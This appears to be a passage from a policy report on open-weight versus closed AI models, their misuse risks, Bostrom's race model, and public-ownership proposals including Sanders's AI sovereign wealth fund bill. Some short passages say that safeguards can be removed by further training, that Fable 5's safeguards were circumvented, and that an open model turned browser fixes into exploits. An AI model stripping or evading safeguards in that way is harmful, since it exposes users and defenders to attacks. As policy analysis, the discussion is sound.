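Buyers want the gap between open and closed models to be as small as possible, but in the third row the closed company can no longer recover a training cost of 1,000. Real AI companies can increase their revenue in other ways, such as charging businesses more than students. They may also earn enough before an open competitor appears, so the time open models take to catch up matters as well as their quality.

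### How far behind the open models are

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi, Zhipu's GLM, DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen. American companies have recently been publishing more. Thinking Machines and Nvidia publish open-weight models, and Amazon released its first, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind on 3 December, and Ergo was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI used a different index in May and found an average lag of four months since January.

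The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was still more than half a year behind in October.

Well-known tests may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public, but eight to ten months when they were private. Amazon (2026) reported a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a common programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9% and Ergo 74.2%, both ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.3%. But on tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which were kept out of Ergo's training, Opus 5.5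 scored 85.3, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. So three months is probably too low an estimate for practical work. The laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, which none of these comparisons include.

### What they cost, and who uses them

Even when a model's weights are free, somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity to run it. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $3 per million output tokens for Ergo, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. In Amazon's own coding tests, an average task cost $1.41 with Ergo and $1.58 with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

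The savings from using open models instead of closed ones vary widely. The investor Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open model was about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper.

Businesses have started to use open models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported in @IT's Japanese article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. This overstates their share of the whole market because it excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's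 revenue grow so fast.

Apart from price, open-weight models appeal to businesses because they can be run on a business's own machines, without sending its code and plans to an AI company that might learn from them. Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model* reports that Amazon is using this worry to promote Ergo. Much the same worry made it hard to negotiate with Celera.

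A foreign customer who has downloaded a model also cannot lose access to it overnight, the way Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026. Governments can still try to stop people from using it. In July the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and within days 235 companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models.

It is less clear who will keep paying to train these models. Amazon, Alibaba and Google can use them to attract cloud customers, and Nvidia can use them to sell chips. China supports its developers partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. A start-up such as Moonshot AI has no other business to cover its costs. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to the previous Kimi model, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. Open release therefore depends on the interests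 of a few companies and one government, and any of these companies can keep its next model closed.

### Naam's case for many AIs

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, wants powerful AI to be as widely available as possible. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and worked at Microsoft for 13 years. In an interview republished in November, Naam (2026, *Plural AI*) calls the concentration of power the greatest risk from AI.

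Naam contrasts two ideas of safety. In the first, the most trustworthy people build a single extremely powerful AI before anyone else, and everyone depends on them to have designed it well. In the second, billions of people have access to many different AIs, and no single flaw or tyrant can bring down the whole system. Naam argues that the second is safer, because some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from giving one person or group too much power. He considers the fear of runaway AI mostly hypothetical, and thinks the burden of proof is on people who want to centralise AI because of it.

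He would also have developers use their AIs to check one another's. This could catch faults that a laboratory's own models miss, or the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues fear in a single project. It would work less well if the AIs had the same faults. American companies accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their models, and a distilled model might share the blind spots of the one it was checking. A model six months behind might also miss what a newer one was doing.

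Several closed laboratories could provide much of this protection without publishing anything. Naam agrees that competition between them is far better than one laboratory alone, and he sees open weights as an addition to that competition. The stronger argument for open weights is that nobody can take them back. If the closed laboratories merged, or a government took them over, people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

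### Misuse that nobody can recall

For the same reason, nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model. When researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could switch the model off and add a filter. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and a critic of open release, explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Some models have fewer safeguards to begin with. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it tested.

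Open models can already do real damage. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM 5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders can use the same models. After attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, it asked closed models for help. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so it used GLM instead. Naam thinks defenders will eventually have the advantage in software, though he expects attacks to get worse first. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

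Naam's argument seems much stronger for hacking than for biology. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. Making a biological weapon also takes materials and laboratory skill, so an attacker gains less from a model's advice than from a working computer program. These requirements give some protection for now, but later protection depends on how much of the practical work future models can explain or automate.

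A shorter lag between closed and open models is good for buyers, but it reduces the head start that a scheme like Project Glasswing gives defenders. One compromise is to publish weights some months after a model goes on sale, once testers know what it can do. @IT reports that developers have been waiting longer to publish, but increasingly for commercial reasons.

Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could by itself pose a real risk of human extinction. That condition is reasonable, but the proof might come only after somebody had published the model. He could answer that a government monopoly on AI would also be very hard to undo. The dispute is largely about which of these mistakes is more likely, and neither side has much direct evidence.

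### Bostrom on openness and racing

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, since software costs almost nothing to copy and more people can use what already exists. He was more worried about the later period when developers come close to building advanced AI. If they publish their code and scientific ideas then, the leading developer may not be far enough ahead to stop and take precautions.

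In the race model, a leader that is ahead by 0.3, with enmity of 0.5, chooses a safety level of 0.6. If openness cuts the lead to 0.1, the safety level falls to 0.2. Openness should also reduce enmity, because losing is less bad if the loser can download the winner's model. But enmity would have to fall to about 0.17 to bring the safety level back to 0.6.

Bostrom did not have the same worry about sharing safety methods or being open about a project's goals, which he thought would probably help in the long term as well. A laboratory can therefore publish its methods for controlling AI without publishing its best model.

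He also noted that the answer depends on whose interests count. If openness makes AI arrive sooner, more people alive today will live to benefit from it. Someone who cares equally about all future generations should worry much less about a delay and much more about whether the transition goes safely.

### When the weights are free but the chips are not

Aguirre also doubts that open models will do much to spread power. Open-source operating systems have existed for decades, yet Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. Google's Android is largely open source, so a company can give away its software and still control the business around it.

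The comparison is a little too pessimistic, because free software did save many companies from paying Microsoft. Most of the internet's servers came to run on it, and start-ups could use it without asking permission. But much of the profit went to the companies that owned the data centres, and Amazon may hope to repeat this with Ergo. Anyone can download the model, but Amazon can charge for running it at more than 400 tokens a second on chips it designed.

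Few people could run the best open models at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. Holding it would take five of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, or ten of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips, and the text the model is working on would need additional memory. Smaller models partly solve this problem. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models from a year earlier, and sometimes more recent ones.

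Most customers can rent chips instead, and competition between hosts keeps the price of an open model close to the cost of running it. Free weights therefore spread the benefits of ordinary uses fairly well. They do less to spread power if AI comes to do most skilled work, because power would then depend on how many copies someone can run. The economist Clemens Fuest's estimate of who has the world's AI infrastructure implies that the United States could run at least 15 times as many copies of the same free model as Europe.

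Control of chips also affects which open models exist. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Closed laboratories have also improved their defences against distillation, and the article suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The US government can delay or weaken the next version of GLM, although it cannot take back the weights of GLM-5.3.

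That would help defenders who want time to repair their software, but it would also make buyers more dependent on a few American companies. Publishing a model also does not reduce the control that Nvidia, TSMC and ASML have over the supply of chips.

To spread the gains without releasing dangerous models, Aguirre suggests public and non-profit AI laboratories, payments to the people whose work trained the models, and public ownership of a large part of the AI companies.

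## A public stake in AI companies: the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund bill

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would give the American public half of every large AI company in the country. Altman and President Trump have suggested much smaller public stakes. All three want ordinary people to gain from AI as owners, partly because AI may reduce what they can earn by working.

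### Why ownership could matter more

Suppose 100 people together produce $10 million a year. They receive $6 million of it in wages, or $60,000 each. The other $4 million is profit, which goes to the ten of them who own the businesses. Then AI takes over much of the work. Output doubles to $20 million, but wages fall to $5 million, or $50,000 each. The ten owners now share $15 million in profit, while the other ninety people are poorer even though output has doubled.

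If a public fund owned a fifth of the businesses and divided its profits equally, everybody would get another $30,000. People with no shares of their own would then have $80,000, which is more than they started with.

The economist Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all the work that growth depends on. In the model, a person's pay settles at the cost of the computing power that could do the same job, and labour's share of income falls towards zero as the economy grows.

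But a smaller share does not have to mean lower pay. If wages in the example rose to $8 million, their share would still fall from 60% to 40%, yet everyone would earn $80,000 without any fund. This could happen if some tasks still needed people, since those tasks would become more valuable as everything else got cheaper. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence of widespread disruption to jobs by July 2026. That is reassuring about the AI of mid-2026, but it is little evidence of what would happen with AI that could do nearly everything.

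A public fund is a reasonable hedge because it would be worth most if AI replaced workers and raised profits, which is when people would need it most. But it has to own the companies that make those profits. If competition between AI developers passes most of the gains to the businesses that use AI, a fund that holds only AI developers will miss those gains.

### What the bill would take

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, or advanced robots. A model counts as large if its training used at least 10²⁵ calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty.

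Each company would pay a tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the government 50% of the total. For example, a company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government. It would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders would own half as much of it as before.

The company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued new ones, including those it gave to employees as pay, although Sanders describes the tax as one-time. Suppose a company is worth $200 billion and the fund already owns half. If the company sells $20 billion of new shares to investors, it must also give the fund an equal number for free. The company is now worth $220 billion, and the fund owns $110 billion of it and the new investors $20 billion. The old private shareholders have $90 billion instead of $100 billion. AI companies need enormous amounts of capital, and this rule would push them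 to borrow it rather than sell shares.

A start-up would lose half its equity as soon as its receipts passed $200 million, which would discourage investors from backing one.

Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from everything else they do, which is very little time for some of the largest companies in the world. The separated businesses could not share directors or enter joint ventures with each other. Read literally, the rules would also stop a company with non-AI businesses from owning part of an AI company, so Amazon and Google might have to sell or move their shares in Anthropic.

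### Half the votes

The fund would get half of every class of share, so special voting rights would not protect a company's founders. At Anthropic, it would have as many general votes as all the other shareholders combined. At SpaceX, it would hold half of the ten-vote shares whose holders decide whether Musk stays. With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal, and pass one if any other shareholder agreed.

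A new body, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, would cast the votes. The president would pick its seven members from lists written by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Sanders describes the lists as bipartisan, but from January 2027 both leaders will be Democrats.

The commission would put as many directors as it could on each company's board. These directors would promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and nobody could sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit. At present Anthropic's directors only have to balance such goals against shareholders' interests.

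The bill would give binding power to someone outside the companies, which the companies' own promises to share their gains do not. Foreign governments would get none of that power, so control would be collaborative only within the United States.

The commission also could not use its votes to coordinate competing companies. It could vote for better safety testing at OpenAI and, separately, at Anthropic, but it apparently could not make both slow down together, which is the kind of agreement that the race models support. Congress would need to pass another law for that, such as the ban on superintelligence that Sanders proposed in September.

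### How much each American would get

The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at June 2026 share prices, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. Half-stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI would account for only about $1.2 trillion of that at recent valuations. Most of the rest would presumably come from chipmakers such as Nvidia and from the data-centre businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

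Seven trillion dollars is about $20,000 for each American. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of the fund's value a year, or about $1,000 per person. A more cautious 4% would be about $800. (The headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) makes the payment twelve times too large.)

Congress would have to approve the spending, and it could put the whole amount into health care, education or housing instead of sending people cheques. In the example of the 100 people, $1,000 would replace a tenth of the wages each person lost to AI, so the fund would have to grow tenfold to replace all the lost wages.

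The source of the cash is also unclear. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends because the fund could not sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). To collect $350 billion a year on half the shares, the fund would need the companies to pay $700 billion in total dividends. That is more than 20 times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and Sanders admitted that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Chipmakers could pay more, but the fund seems unable to pay out $1,000 a year for now unless it sells shares. The bill may allow this, since it provides only that no payout shall require a sale.

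People outside the United States would receive nothing directly, which is hard to reconcile with the bill's statement that the wealth from AI "must benefit humanity". If Congress divided the same $350 billion among everyone alive, each person would get about $44. Foreign investors in the companies would lose half of their stake in the AI business, and the gain would go to Americans.

### The bill's prospects

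The bill, S. 4825, has not become law. In August BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed Sanders as its only sponsor and showed no action since 18 June, when the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress will be friendlier to the bill. Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but that is well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Sanders plans to reintroduce his ban on superintelligence in January, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), but it is not clear whether he will also reintroduce the fund bill.

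### Smaller stakes, without the votes

OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) suggested a "Public Wealth Fund". As quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest both in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI, and perhaps pay the returns directly to citizens. This is a better hedge than Sanders's fund, because it would still gain if the profits from AI went to the companies that use it. The Decoder points out that OpenAI did not explain how to finance the fund.

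By July Altman had a more definite idea, which was for every leading American laboratory to give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. OpenAI's 5% was worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, or $125 for each American. A 4% annual payout would give each American $5 a year. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reports that others in the industry have discussed stakes of 1% to 5%.

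OpenAI made its offer while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. In *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026), investors said the offer looked like a publicity stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that the laboratories may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A gift made for such reasons can still be useful, but 5% is little to give up for a friendlier regulator. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (NPR), Sanders said that Altman was "not enthusiastic" about giving up half.

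Trump also likes the idea of a public stake. He said in June that it would make the American public a partner in the companies and that people would then like AI better. His officials had discussed putting AI shares into "Trump Accounts", according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. These accounts give $1,000, invested in the stock market, to each child born from 2025 to 2028.

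The second Trump administration has agreed to take stakes in 41 companies, including the chipmaker Intel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* found that more than half of these deals were still only announcements. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. These deals don't give citizens a dividend, because Congress has not created a fund to pay one.

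In October, *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) proposed giving people shares of their own. Cannon, a technology investor who once advised the Obama White House, would put $1,000 to $5,000 for each eligible adult into an index of technology stocks. Accounts of $1,000 for everyone over 18 would cost roughly $270 billion, or $190 billion if limited to households with less than $500,000 in wealth. She would start with a $5 billion pilot of a million accounts, which rich beneficiaries of the AI boom could pay for.

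Cannon calculates that $1,000 invested in the Nasdaq-100 index ten years ago would have gained $5,727, a return of 21% a year. She concedes that this may not continue. At 7% a year, the gain would be only about $970. An advantage of her plan is that a later Congress could not easily spend the money, because it would already belong to individuals.

| Plan | Size of the stake | Who votes the shares | Who gets the income |
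|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each company | A federal commission | Americans, through payments or public services |
| Altman's fund | 5% of each leading laboratory | Undecided | Americans, probably through dividends |
| Trump's stakes | Whatever each company agrees to | Depends on the deal | The government, perhaps with some for Trump Accounts |
| Cannon's accounts | Whatever the seed money buys | Probably the fund managers | The account holders |

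Sanders's bill is the only one of these plans that aims to share control as well as income. He wants the public to have "the ability to stand up and say no".

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has paid a dividend from its oil money every year since 1982, under governments of both parties. Sanders's summary of his bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, values the Alaska Permanent Fund at more than $89 billion. That is about $120,000 per resident, six times what his own fund would hold per American. Yet Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same amount he expects his fund to pay.

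The main reason is that most of what Alaska now takes from the fund pays for public services. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but the legislature decides each year how much to pay in dividends. The governor vetoed about half of the dividend money in 2016, and the state supreme court upheld the veto. The payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 a year later. Sanders's bill would leave the same decision to Congress, so the payment would probably rise and fall with the budget. It would also protect the capital less well than Alaska does, because Congress can change an ordinary law more easily than Alaskans can change their constitution.

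Norway's fund, worth around $2 trillion, supports the national budget rather than paying citizens directly. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year. Governments of the left and right have mostly kept to a limit of this kind, which is good evidence that a democracy can avoid overspending a very large fund. But the fund invests only abroad and generally owns no more than 10% of any company, so Norwegian ministers have little reason to treat a domestic company leniently to protect the fund, and the fund can survive the failure of any one industry. Sanders's fund, by contrast, would hold half of a single industry, mostly in the United States.

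Both funds also began with oil revenue that already belonged to the state, an objection Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute raises in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Supporters of the bill answer, as *Democratising AI* did, that the public helped make AI. Without the public's data "the models are worthless", according to the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *Sharing the Algorithm*, likewise defend a one-time tax paid in shares partly because developers trained on millions of copyrighted works without permission.

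That is a fair argument for a claim on the companies that train models. It is much weaker for Nvidia, which does not use other people's books to make its chips. Chips and data centres would probably supply most of the $7 trillion. The argument also gives writers in other countries, such as Nigeria, the same claim as American writers.

### An owner that also regulates

DeHaven's larger objection is that a government cannot regulate a company neutrally while owning part of it. He told CBS News that the government would be like a referee with a stake in the teams. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), so the government would want the company to grow.

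The government already has an interest in the companies' profits because it taxes them, taking $21 of every $100 and leaving $79 for the shareholders. If it owned half the shares, it would have a claim on another $39.50, nearly tripling its interest to $60.50. Voters would have an interest too, like the shareholders in Bostrom's plan. Sanders would counter these interests by making safety one of the commission's goals, but the commission would be under pressure to produce the $1,000.

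Making the shares non-voting would not solve this problem, because the government would still want higher profits and would have one less way to ask the companies for anything else. Spreading the fund's money across many industries, as Norway does, would help more.

Non-voting shares would address the worry about power much better. Under the bill, a president with influence over the commission would have a say in every leading American laboratory, chipmaker and large data-centre business. This would be less dangerous than the single project that Davidson and colleagues warn about, because the laboratories would still have separate staff and models, but it would be a step towards it. Other governments might see it the same way and speed up their own AI programmes.

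The bill has some protections against this. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, publish their votes every quarter and stay out of AI companies for five years afterwards. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. But Trump has already challenged similar limits on his power to dismiss officials, and a later Congress could repeal the rest.

If the fund gave up its votes, supporters would lose an important advantage, because a director can object to a dangerous project before anyone outside the company hears of it, while a regulator usually finds out later. However, Congress could give inspectors the same access without making the government an owner, and the inspection rules would also cover companies in which the public held no shares.

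### Buying at the peak

AI shares may be overpriced. The Congressional Research Service notes that American share prices were historically high in August 2026, and that booms in canals, railways and internet companies all ended in crashes. Gains can also shrink quickly. The government's stake in Intel, bought for $8.9 billion, rose to as much as $61 billion and then fell within weeks to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

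This is mainly a problem for plans that pay for their shares, such as Cannon's. Sanders's fund would get its shares free, so taxpayers would have no purchase money to lose. But if Congress had committed $350 billion a year to housing and health care and AI shares then fell by half, the permitted payout would soon fall to $175 billion, because the bill averages the fund's value over only one year. Congress would have to cut the programmes or find the money elsewhere, possibly in a recession.

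The tax would also cost existing shareholders money. Eight large technology companies with significant AI business make up more than 40% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index has over $40,000 in those eight. If all their business counted as AI, the tax would cost her about $20,000, as much as her share of the new fund. Her actual loss would be smaller, because the tax exempts the companies' other business. Still, 58% of American adults own stock, so many of them would be paying for part of their own dividend.

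### Taxing profits instead

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." in a post that Axios quoted. An extra tax of 12 percentage points on $3 trillion of profit would raise $360 billion, slightly more than Sanders's fund would pay out. With a tax, the government would not have to value private companies, sit on their boards or persuade them to pay dividends. The tax could also cover every business that profits from AI. Amodei has suggested financing a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or by raising the tax on capital gains, according to Roll Call.

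Taxation would probably avoid a long court fight, too. Reason describes Sanders's bill as seizing property, and the Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it under the Constitution. A court might decide that taking half a company is not a tax, and the government would then have to pay for the shares.

The case for taking shares rather than taxing profits is that AI companies do not yet make close to $3 trillion. As with the windfall clause, a company that spends all its revenue on computing power would owe little, but its shares may already be very valuable. Companies can also move profits to low-tax countries, whereas a shareholder owns part of the company wherever it books its profits. Congress might therefore do best to take a small, non-voting stake now and rely on taxes once the companies make large profits.

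Taxes would also give other countries revenue, which the bill does not. A foreign government can tax what American AI companies sell to its citizens, although the US government has threatened tariffs against countries that tax American technology companies this way.
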